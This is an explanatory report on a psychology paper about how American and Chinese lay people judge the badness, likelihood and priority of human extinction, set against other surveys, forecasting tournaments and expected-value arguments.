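# "Beliefs about the End of Humanity": what lay people think about human extinction and its prevention

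## What is the paper, and how were its studies done?

"Beliefs about the End of Humanity" is a psychology paper about what ordinary people think of human extinction. Its four authors surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China between July 2022 and March 2024 to learn how bad people think extinction would be, how likely they think it is, and how highly they rank preventing it among the things society could do.

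Most participants thought extinction would be bad, and American participants wanted the world to spend far more on preventing it than they believed it spends now. But they did not put prevention ahead of everything else. The median American put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, and thought it would have to reach about 30% this century before prevention became society's highest priority. The authors tried to change how people rank prevention in two experiments, but the ranking did not change.

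The final version, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Scientific Reports* on 20 February 2026. In 2024, when it was still a working paper, Matthew Coleman was at Northeastern University, Lucius Caviola at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Joshua Lewis at New York University (NYU) and Geoffrey Goodwin at the University of Pennsylvania. By 2026, Coleman had moved to Harvard (the article also lists Northeastern) and Caviola to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Lewis teaches marketing at NYU's Stern business school and studies, among other things, whether people neglect low-probability risks. Goodwin is a professor of psychology who works on moral psychology and reasoning.

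The Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018 and closed in July 2025, did research in philosophy, economics and psychology for people who want to do the most good, and it published a good deal on threats to humanity's survival. According to Behavioral Scientist, Coleman directs Giving Multiplier, a donation platform that Caviola co-created to introduce people to effective giving. The idea that preventing extinction deserves very high priority is familiar in these circles. This background doesn't in itself bias a survey, but it probably explains why the authors set out to learn why society does not do more about extinction, a question which presupposes that one might expect it to.

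### Why ask the public?

Coleman and colleagues argue that lay beliefs matter in practice because the policies specialists recommend may fail if people do not understand or accept them. This could happen if the public and specialists disagree about nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence or climate change. The researchers do not assume that specialists are always right. A disagreement can come from a public misconception, but it can also reflect a concern that specialists should take more seriously.

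There is also a psychological reason. People usually judge a risk from experience, feeling or imagination, and nobody has experienced human extinction. The idea of human extinction is fairly new. Religious traditions have long foretold the end of the world, but many of them describe upheavals that humanity survives. According to the paper, thinkers only began in the Enlightenment to treat the permanent end of the species as a real possibility and to ask whether it would be bad.

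Philosophers still disagree about that last question. Extinction is bad only insofar as it causes suffering on some ethical theories, but on others it is among the worst things that could happen, because it would also prevent everything humanity might have done later. How much effort prevention deserves depends heavily on which theory one accepts.

### Expected value

"Beliefs about the End of Humanity" compares people's priorities with a standard of rational choice, expected value theory. Under this theory, the rational choice is the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

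The authors' own example is a choice between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and the certainty of saving one. Counting only lives saved, the sums are:

- the gamble: 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 0 = 100 lives
- the sure thing: 1.00 × 1 = 1 life

So the gamble comes out a hundred times better, even though nine times in ten it saves nobody.

The same arithmetic can make extinction the top priority. Suppose some measure would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives. Counting future generations as well makes the number much larger. So even a small risk of extinction might deserve more effort than problems that are certainly happening now.

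The argument depends partly on a moral view on which those lives, or humanity's future, count for that much. It also depends on tractability, meaning how far society could reduce the risk if it tried. The calculation uses the *reduction* in risk that an action brings about, so a large risk that nobody can reduce gives no reason to spend anything on it. Cost matters as well, since the same money could do good elsewhere. The authors therefore asked participants how bad extinction would be and how tractable the risk is, as well as how likely extinction is.

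Coleman and colleagues use the theory as a benchmark for how one might reason, and say that they don't mean it as an account of how ordinary people do reason. They also acknowledge that some other theories of rational choice allow for more aversion to risk, and that the lexical precautionary principle puts avoiding a catastrophe ahead of any amount of ordinary benefit. A participant who departs from expected value is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

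The authors predicted that people would be reluctant to rank extinction prevention strictly above other social issues. They considered two ways people might arrive at their ranking. People might work it out, at least roughly, from their beliefs about how likely extinction is, how bad it would be and how likely it is that it can be prevented, or their ranking might be more or less fixed regardless of those beliefs. A survey alone can't easily distinguish these explanations, because both are compatible with someone thinking extinction is unlikely and ranking its prevention low. An experiment can distinguish them better by changing one of the beliefs, or how people reason from them, and testing whether the ranking changes. The authors therefore ran three surveys and two experiments.

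### From working paper to article

The paper first circulated as Global Priorities Institute Working Paper No. 1-2024. The abstract of *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) already includes the five studies and the total of 2,147 participants. The web address of the abstract's page contains an even earlier title. Study 2 took place in March 2024, so the five-study version cannot be older than that, and a version under the first title may well have had fewer studies.

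The authors later renamed the paper. The second version on PsyArXiv, a server where psychologists post manuscripts ahead of journal publication, has the title that the journal eventually used, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Its abstract hardly differs from the 2024 one, but it makes clear that the 5% and the 30% are both American medians, whereas the 2024 abstract attached that label only to the 5%. The peer-reviewed manuscript in Cambridge's repository still has the old title, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, so they may have renamed it late in the process.

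Coleman and colleagues also state one conclusion more confidently in the two abstracts than in the discussion section of the 2026 article. Both abstracts close with the finding that people's judgments about the relative importance of prevention "appear relatively fixed" and hard to change by reasoning. In the discussion, they present this as one plausible explanation and add that they cannot rule out that people partly rely on their beliefs after all. This need not be a change of mind, since a discussion section has more room for doubt than an abstract. The sample sizes, dates and results in this report come from the article, which gives the fullest account of the methods.

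### The five studies

| Study | Date | Country | Platform | Final sample | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | July 2022 | US | Prolific | 185 | Survey: is extinction bad, how likely is it, how likely would it have to be to become the top priority; also whether anything can reduce the risk, and how much the world should spend |
| 1b | February 2023 | China | Lucid | 143 | Survey: the first three questions of Study 1a, in Mandarin |
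| 2 | March 2024 | US | Prolific | 251 | Survey: badness and likelihood; a ranking of eight social issues; who could reduce the risk |
| 3 | January 2023 | US | Prolific | 1,000 | Experiment: one group first considered a risk to a city of one million people; both groups then weighed extinction against other issues |
| 4 | March 2023 | US | Prolific | 568 | Experiment: one group first took a 10–15 minute lesson in expected value; both groups then weighed extinction against other issues |

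The studies are numbered by topic, not date. Their chronological order is 1a, 3, 1b, 4, 2. Study 2, the survey in which people ranked eight social issues, came a year after both experiments. Studies 1a and 1b were part of a larger study.

Coleman and colleagues state that they pre-registered Studies 2 and 3, which means they publicly recorded each study's plan before collecting the data. This helps prevent researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data, when they can usually find something that looks like a result. The article mentions no pre-registration for Studies 1a, 1b and 4. This is a modest worry for the surveys, since they mostly yield simple percentages and medians. In Study 4, the main results went against the researchers' predictions, whereas wishful analysis tends to produce results that support them.

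The authors have posted the data, analysis code and full materials for all five studies on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, under the project code kg9fw.

### How good are the samples?

The paper is about what people believe, but 93% of its participants (2,004 of 2,147) were American.

The participants were also all Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. People who sign up differ from the general population in ways that are hard to identify, and the article's methods section describes no quotas or weights to make the samples match the national population. This matters much more for the surveys, whose percentages might be different in the general population, than for the experiments. In an experiment, chance decides who gets the lesson or the extra question, so the two groups should be alike whatever population they come from,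 though the result might still not carry over to everyone else.

The surveys are also small. Even a perfectly random sample of 185 people would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way on a percentage near 50%, and one of 143 people about 8 points. The actual error could be larger, because the formula doesn't account for who chooses to sign up. Errors of this size make fine comparisons unreliable but need not overturn broad findings, such as a clear majority calling extinction bad.

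The Chinese sample is the weakest. The authors recruited 202 people through Lucid, an online sampling platform, and excluded 59 of them (29%) for failing an attention check, a question that catches people who answer without reading. In Study 1a they excluded 13 of 198 people (under 7%) for the same reason. The Chinese survey accounted for 9% of the recruits across all five studies, but just over half of the 116 people excluded.

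Dropping inattentive people was the right decision, but when this many fail, it seems likely that some of those who passed were not reading closely either. A few people clicking at random can raise a low median, because random clicks on a scale from 0% to 100% average 50%.

The remaining participants were also younger than the Americans in Study 1a, with an average age of 35 against 39, and a smaller share were women (38% against 47%). Professional translators put the questionnaire into Mandarin and a native speaker reviewed it, which is reasonable care. But the two surveys differ in platform, language and date as well as country, so culture is only one possible explanation for any difference in their results. If the results match, the effects of two differences may have cancelled out.

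The wording also differs. In July 2022, the authors asked Americans in Study 1a how likely extinction is in the next 100 years. In February 2023, they asked Chinese participants in Study 1b about this century, which had just under 78 years left. If the risk were small and the same every year, a perfectly consistent person would give an answer more than a quarter higher to the American question than to the Chinese one. Few people are that consistent, and the real effect is probably small, but it would raise the American figures relative to the Chinese ones. Study 1a has a similar mismatch within it, since the authors referred to this century when they asked how likely extinction would *have* to be.

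The American studies excluded few people. Study 2 excluded 7 of 258, all because they did not finish. Study 4 excluded 37 of 605, who failed an attention or comprehension check or did not complete the survey. Only one of Study 4's two groups took the lesson, which had its own comprehension checks, so exclusions may have been uneven between the groups and left that group slightly more patient or more numerate than the other. Because only about 6% were excluded, this could not have distorted the comparison by much.

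The article was published in 2026 but reports opinion from 2022 to 2024. All the fieldwork was finished by March 2024, almost two years before publication, and four of the five studies were finished a year before the fifth.

Better American samples should come from *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project on public views of human extinction and of the global catastrophes that might lead to it. The US National Science Foundation is funding it from 15 May 2025 to 30 April 2028. The institute lists it among the current projects of Branden Johnson, a senior scientist who studies how people perceive risk. The plan includes nationally representative surveys, experiments (some of them testing messages about risk), focus groups and interviews. The researchers intend to ask how much people want done about extinction if that means doing less about other global problems, a trade-off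 close to the one Coleman and colleagues studied. They also want to find out how many people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it. The project page lists no results yet.

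## How bad and how likely do people think human extinction is?

In each survey, between 66% and 70% of participants said human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good.

| Survey | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (US, 2022) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| Study 1b (China, 2023) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| Study 2 (US, 2024) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

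In Study 2, Coleman and colleagues then asked the same people how bad extinction would be, from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). The average answer was 5.56. About 74% answered above 4, more than the 66% who had earlier called extinction bad. So at least 19 of the 251 participants had said "good" or "neither" and then chose 5, 6 or 7. Some people who didn't call extinction bad were therefore probably not indifferent to it.

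The Americans in Study 1a also rated a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad. They most strongly endorsed three reasons for thinking it bad: all human progress would be lost, humanity would fail in its duty to protect future generations, and the people dying would suffer.

About half of participants imagined a sudden end and half a gradual one, but most pictured a catastrophe that kills everyone alive and involves great suffering. Extinction could also happen without catastrophe or suffering, for example if people stopped having children. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad, so the suffering they imagined only partly explains why they thought extinction would be bad.

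### Is extinction worse than a catastrophe with survivors?

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found a somewhat higher figure, with 78% of 183 Americans calling extinction bad. Participants could only choose "bad" or "not bad", and the lack of a middle option probably explains much of the difference. Caviola is an author of both papers, so they are not entirely independent.

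The more interesting part of the 2019 paper is about what people compare extinction with. It builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to consider three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of people
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody would rank these outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the step from peace to 99% dead is a greater loss than the step from 99% to 100%. He expected most people to say it is, but he thought the last 1% made the greater difference, because humanity could recover from the smaller war and go on to have a very long future.

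Schubert and colleagues replaced the 99% with 80% and asked members of the public the same question. In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and going from 80% to 100% adds another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only those deaths should find the first step four times as bad as the second, but someone who gives enough weight to the future should find the second step worse. The researchers describe this latter view as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

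Most people did not find human extinction uniquely bad. To find out why, the researchers also gave other participants altered versions of the question. The table shows the share who thought the final step was the greater loss, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| What participants considered | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes with nothing added | 23% | 19% |
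| The same catastrophes, but for zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophes that sterilize people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A very long and much better future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The evidence for this is fairly good, since participants were randomly assigned to read different versions and most of the results held in both countries. The exception is the effect of the sterilization version, which was clear in Britain but just short of statistical significance in the United States (p = 0.059).

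The last row needs more care because those participants read that the future *would* be wonderful, with no war, crime or depression, which few people seem to believe. The 183 Americans in the first study expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who were more optimistic judged extinction to be worse. So the public might accept much of Parfit's reasoning but reject his conclusion because they are less optimistic about the future.

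These results are compatible with Study 1a, where two of the reasons people endorsed were about human progress and future generations. Coleman and colleagues supplied the list of reasons, and people can agree that a reason is strong when someone mentions it without thinking of it unprompted. The reminder about long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

The result also affects the expected-value argument for preventing extinction. If only people alive today count, a catastrophe that kills 80% of them is 80% as bad as extinction, so there is little reason to single out extinction among enormous disasters.

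There is some evidence that people care about how long humanity lasts, not only about how many people live and how happy they are. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a poster abstract by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people preferred a world with one million people at a time for 300,000 years to one with a billion people at a time for 300 years. Both worlds add up to 300 billion years of human life, and the researchers held happiness constant, so someone who cared only about the total amount of happy life would have no preference.

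The authors take this as support for a separate wish that humanity should continue. They planned to test whether people have this wish because their own lives feel more meaningful if humanity lasts a long time. The abstract gives no sample size or percentages, so it's hard to know how strong the preference is. Some participants may have disliked the 300-year option just because 300 years is soon.

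The poster and the three-outcomes study probably differ because the poster's choice is explicitly about how long humanity lasts. The three-outcomes question involves billions of deaths but doesn't mention the future, so the future is easier to overlook.

### How likely do people think it is?

In the three surveys by Coleman and colleagues, participants gave these estimates:

| Survey | Median | Mean | Share answering 1% or more |
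|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (US) | 5% | 20.1% | 73.5% |
| Study 2 (US) | 5% | 15.4% | 76.7% |
| Study 1b (China) | 15% | 22.5% | 75.5% |

The authors expected lower estimates in China, reasoning that people in collectivist societies may worry less about technological risks and tend to be more optimistic about the future. Instead, the Chinese median was three times the American one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). If the two populations held the same views, samples of this size would still differ by at least this much about one time in ten. This is weak evidence that the countries differ, but it doesn't show that they agree. Careless answers may also have raised the Chinese median.

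The means are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose nine people answer:

0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 90%

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by nine, 180 ÷ 9 = 20%. The two highest answers contribute 140 of the 180 points. If the last person had said 30% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to about 13% and the median would stay at 5%. Nobody can answer below 0%, so no low answers can balance the high ones. The median therefore better describes a typical participant, and "the public thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction" would be a misleading summary.

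Another survey supports the American figure. In July 2018, an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 395 Americans a similar question on a different platform, and reported the results in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was again 5%, and the mean was 16%. The most common answer was zero, which a fifth of participants gave.

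### What does the 5% mean?

Even a median that has been replicated several times could partly depend on how researchers ask the question. The best evidence for this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its main participants were specialists in risks to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public.

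Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the survey in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The researchers recruited people through Prolific and first asked them to estimate the chance of extinction as a percentage. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5%, the same as in the American surveys by Coleman and colleagues. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

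The researchers then went back to the same people and gave them about ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time participants filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

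Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000. According to Karger, this happened because most people have little feel for small probabilities and often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He illustrated this by paraphrasing an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes extinction at perhaps 15%.

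This result doesn't show that people actually believe the chance is 1 in 15 million. The researchers changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The examples may also have lowered people's answers. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number available. Karger notes that they may have been badly miscalibrated, or may just have meant that the risk is very low.

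The percentage format also biases answers, but in the other direction. In the 2018 survey, 20% of participants put the chance of extinction in the next 100 years at 0% and 12% put it at 1%, but only 4% gave an answer in between. People who think extinction is possible but extremely unlikely have few natural answers on a percentage scale, and may treat 1% as the lowest one.

This is a serious problem for one of the paper's claims. Coleman and colleagues reason that putting the chance of extinction below something like 1 in 10,000 could explain why people don't make prevention the top priority, but they reject this explanation because the estimates were far higher. The median of 5% is 500 times that threshold, but the median of 1 in 15 million is 1,500 times lower than it. Whether the public thinks extinction is "relatively likely", as one of the article's headings says, therefore depends on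 the format of the question. They do warn that estimates may depend heavily on wording and that many people struggle with probabilities. They cite the tournament report, but only for the specialists' estimates.

The percentages are still useful for comparing two answers from the same person on the same scale. This is safer than taking either answer literally, because the format may distort both in a similar way.

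### Naming a cause, or asking when

Mentioning a particular cause can also change the answer. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated a median answer of 15% and a mean of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance.

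This median is three times the one in Study 2, which Coleman and colleagues ran on the same platform nine months later, even though Study 2 asked about extinction from any cause, which can't be less likely than extinction from AI. Different people answered the two surveys, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. Naming AI probably made the danger easier to imagine. The poll also asked people what they thought of a public statement about "the risk of extinction from AI", which may have added to the effect. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, where people answered in words, an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely".

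Few people in Britain name AI as a likely cause of human extinction unless prompted. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults to list the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 58% of the British public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, and 9% AI. People answering a general question about extinction may therefore not take AI into account.

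The results differ again when people are asked when extinction will happen. Coleman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less. They cite a textbook on survey methods, but several citations in that part of the article seem to be off by one, and the intended source is almost certainly the next entry in the list, Tonn's *Beliefs about Human Extinction* (2009). In Tonn's web survey of nearly 600 people, 45% believed that humans would become extinct. Many of them thought this could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, and others put it 5,000 or more years away.

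The 3.1% is consistent with the 5% median, because a person can think that extinction will probably come in several thousand years and also that there is a 5% chance of it this century. The 3.1% suggests that few people *expect* extinction any time soon, which is easy to forget when looking at the means.

### Do the public and the experts agree?

Coleman and colleagues call the public's estimates "remarkably high" and comparable to those of extinction experts. They cite the XPT, in which the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, close to Americans' estimate of 5%.

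But the tournament included 89 superforecasters as well as 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute. The median superforecaster gave extinction a 1% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a figure the article doesn't mention. By that standard, the typical American estimate is five times too high and the typical Chinese estimate is fifteen times too high.

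Neither group is an obvious authority. The experts know more about the particular dangers, but they may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can, and extinction is a prominent concern among them. The superforecasters have better forecasting records, but those records are on short-term questions.

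Four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the disagreement between the two sides. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

The public's and the experts' estimates may also be similar only because both groups were asked for percentages. The public's 5% fell sharply when the question included odds and examples. The experts' 6% might fall too, but the institute had not tested this on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. Experts' answers would probably change less, because they have usually thought about the question before.

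### Expecting the end of the world

Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* and found that about a third believed the world would end within their lifetime. The sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

This would be hard to reconcile with a median of 5% over a century if "the world will end" meant human extinction. The closest comparison in the 2018 survey is the 13% of participants who put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. But Matthew Billet, the lead author, told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that while some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, others mean the collapse or transformation of civilization, or the destruction of the Earth. Some expect a utopia afterwards, which implies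 that people would survive.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that evangelical Protestants and Muslims were especially likely to believe that a divine force would bring about the end of the world, and that they tended to see it more positively. Believers who look forward to the end of the world can tell Coleman and colleagues, without contradicting themselves, that human extinction would be terrible and has no chance of happening.

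Billet and colleagues also asked each participant about one kind of global risk, such as environmental or technological risk, and about extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risk as more severe and were more willing to support such measures, while people who expected a divine cause were less willing. These correlations can't establish that the beliefs cause the attitudes.

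## How important do people think preventing extinction is?

In Coleman and colleagues' Study 1a, 92.4% of participants thought humanity could take actions that would reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. So a belief that nothing can be done is unlikely to explain why people don't put prevention first.

"At least slightly" is a low bar, though. In Study 4, participants rated how far they agreed that society can *meaningfully* reduce the risk this century. Most still agreed, with 66.9% answering above the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7, but their agreement was mild on average, at 4.92.

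People seem to see preventing extinction mainly as a job for governments. Participants in Study 2 rated how much different actors could do to prevent it if they wanted to, again from 1 to 7. Governments averaged 5.78 and companies 4.87. Social movements, non-profit organizations and influential individuals all averaged just under 4, and ordinary citizens averaged 3.04.

### Extinction on its own

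In Study 1a, 62.7% of participants agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in ...". The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on this and that it should spend 11%.

The typical guess of 2% is probably far too high. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the world spends less than 0.001% of its GDP on reducing the risk, according to *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters* (Singer, Rakić and colleagues, 2025). That would make the guess at least 2,000 times too high. Participants may well have counted all spending on climate change, which may explain some of the gap. Ord told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it wouldn't be fair to count all of it, since most of it doesn't address the extreme scenarios that might threaten humanity's survival.

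The 11% is also more than Ord asks for. He has suggested 1% of world GDP, or perhaps a few percent, and said on the podcast that he didn't know what the world would spend more than that on. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six in the next 100 years. The typical participant thought the danger was smaller than Ord does, but wanted to spend much more on preventing it.

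Some economic models do produce figures near 11%, even for AI risk alone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) found that the best level of spending averaged more than 8% of GDP a year across a range of simulations, although it was zero in some scenarios where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the figure at 10% of consumption or more, even if the risk from AI is only about 1%.

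But participants probably weren't reasoning like this. Their answers varied widely, with a mean of 23.1%, and 1% of world income may sound like almost nothing to someone who isn't thinking about how much money that is. The gap between the two medians is more informative than either median alone, since the same people gave both answers on the same scale.

Even so, people may want more done about other issues too, not just extinction. In the 2018 survey in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the median American rated the government's current priority for preventing extinction at 2.5 out of 10 and thought it should be 6.2. A commenter pointed out that people might say much the same about education, healthcare or any other issue. Study 1a has no comparison that would rule this out.

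### Extinction against seven other issues

In Study 2, Coleman and colleagues asked people to rank eight issues by how important it is for society to prioritize them, from 1 (most important) to 8 (least important). The standard deviation measures how far the answers spread around the average.

| Issue | Average rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
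| Improving education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 | 1.41 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

Preventing extinction ranked sixth. With a sample of 251, the gap between it and law and order could be due to chance, but the gap between it and healthcare is too large for that.

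The average hides a lot of disagreement. Extinction has the largest standard deviation in the table, and it is even larger than the 2.29 that would result if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the eight ranks. This means that the answers bunch towards the top and bottom of the list. For example, ten people would produce about the same average and spread if they ranked extinction like this:

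1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8

Only one of these ten people puts it sixth. Other patterns would fit the figures too, but in all of them many people rank it near the top or bottom. Some people seem to think preventing extinction is among the most important things society can do, while others put it at or near the bottom, so it would be misleading to say that the public considers it a middling issue.

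Schubert and colleagues got a very different result in 2019. They asked 183 Americans how important it was to spend money on reducing extinction risk compared with the government's other spending, such as education, health care and social security. The average answer was 5.43 on a scale from 1 (much less important) to 7 (much more important), so people on average considered reducing extinction risk somewhat more important.

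The question format seems a likelier explanation than a change in opinion by 2024. The 2019 question grouped the other areas as examples, whereas Study 2 made people decide whether extinction comes before healthcare, then before poverty, and so on. People can more easily put extinction ahead of "other areas" than ahead of each one.

### How likely would extinction have to be?

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would need to be this century for preventing it to become the highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States (Study 1a) and 40% in China (Study 1b), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The likelihood participants required was higher than their own estimate of the risk for 71.4% of Americans and 64.3% of Chinese participants. Coleman and colleagues conclude that most people don't think extinction is likely enough for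 preventing it to be the highest priority. Ord's estimate of one in six is also below the median required likelihood in both countries.

But 116 of the 185 participants in the same American sample (62.7%) agreed that preventing extinction should *already* be the very highest priority. Since 132 participants gave a required likelihood above their own estimate, at least 63 (116 + 132 − 185), or 34%, must have done both. They said that prevention should come first, but also implied that extinction is too unlikely to justify this. The number could be as high as 116.

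The agreement figure is probably the less reliable of the two. "Beliefs about the End of Humanity" notes that this question considered extinction in isolation. It is easy to agree with a statement about preventing extinction when no alternatives are mentioned, and some people may have taken "very highest priority" to mean "very important". The 2018 survey let people say that prevention is important without putting it first, and only 36 of 395 (9%) chose 10 out of 10, the point for "number one priority".

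The required likelihoods people gave may also be inaccurate. Few will have thought about such a threshold before, and some may have imagined an emergency in which governments drop everything else. That would require a higher likelihood than ranking extinction prevention as the top priority.

The spending answers are also hard to reconcile with the ranking. If extinction ranked sixth and received 11% of world income, and the five issues above it each received at least as much, the six together would take up at least 66% of world income. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the mismatch suggests that the 11% expresses strong support rather than a share of a worked-out budget.

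### Is a high threshold a mistake?

Requiring a likelihood as high as 30% can be reasonable, even if it looks strange given what is at stake, because the expected value of an action depends on how much of the risk it removes and how much it costs. Coleman and colleagues say it's unclear why people set the threshold so high.

Suppose a government has a budget that could save 24,000 lives through better healthcare. It could instead spend the money on removing some fraction of the extinction risk. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the lives it would save in expectation are:

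fraction removed × likelihood of extinction × 8,000,000,000

Prevention is the better choice when this comes to more than 24,000. The likelihood at which that happens depends on the fraction:

- if the budget removes 1% of the risk, prevention wins once extinction is more than 0.03% likely
- if it removes 0.001% of the risk, prevention wins only once extinction is more than 30% likely

Two people who care equally about human life could give thresholds a thousand times apart just because they disagree about what the money would achieve. The one who expects it to achieve less could still truthfully say that humanity can reduce the risk "at least slightly". Study 1a didn't ask people how large a reduction they had in mind, so a high threshold doesn't by itself show that anyone reasoned badly.

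In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to a set of American programs against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They project that these programs would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save an expected 181,500 American lives. They value this benefit at $646 billion, counting each life at $7 million and discounting the total because the benefit comes later.

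The programs are therefore worth funding even if we give no weight to future generations. But this is a weaker claim than saying they should be society's highest priority, since someone could support all of them and still rank healthcare first.

For people who do count future generations, the level of risk can drop out of the calculation entirely. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life: this one and an expected four more. If the risk is 2%, survival is worth fifty. The value of halving this century's risk is then:

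- from 20% to 10%: 0.10 × 5 = half a century of human life
- from 2% to 1%: 0.01 × 50 = half a century of human life

With the larger risk, there is more danger to remove but a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel out. This assumes the risk stays the same in every later century. If the danger will soon pass, reducing it now is worth much more.

Probably few participants were reasoning in any of these ways. In the 2018 survey, people who thought extinction was more likely wanted the government to give it more priority, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2). Differences in estimated likelihood accounted for less than 4% of the variation in how much priority people wanted.

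Coleman and colleagues write that many experts would make extinction prevention a top priority at far lower likelihoods than the public would, because the stakes are so high. They cite no source for this and didn't ask experts in their studies. It is probably true of many philosophers who give great weight to future generations. According to *High risk, low reward*, people often hold that reducing such risks is astronomically more valuable than tackling problems like global poverty. The economic models also justify large spending at a risk of around 1%, though they don't necessarily make prevention the top priority. But Ord, a leading advocate of the view that humanity neglects these risks, suggests spending less than the median participant does.

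### Other reasons to rank extinction lower

Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured beliefs about tractability only coarsely. Some participants may think society can reduce the risk, but by too little to justify a large investment. Others may think it can be reduced in principle, but nobody knows which actions would work. Some may believe extinction is inevitable in the long run, so lowering the risk for a while makes little difference. Any of these people could have said yes to the question in Study 1a.

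"Beliefs about the End of Humanity" also doesn't closely examine how strongly people prioritize those alive now over humanity's future. This could explain much of the ranking, since healthcare, poverty, education and homelessness are all problems people can see around them. But it can't explain all of it, because car crashes kill people now and came last. Participants may also have been thinking about how many people each problem affects, or how much government action would help.

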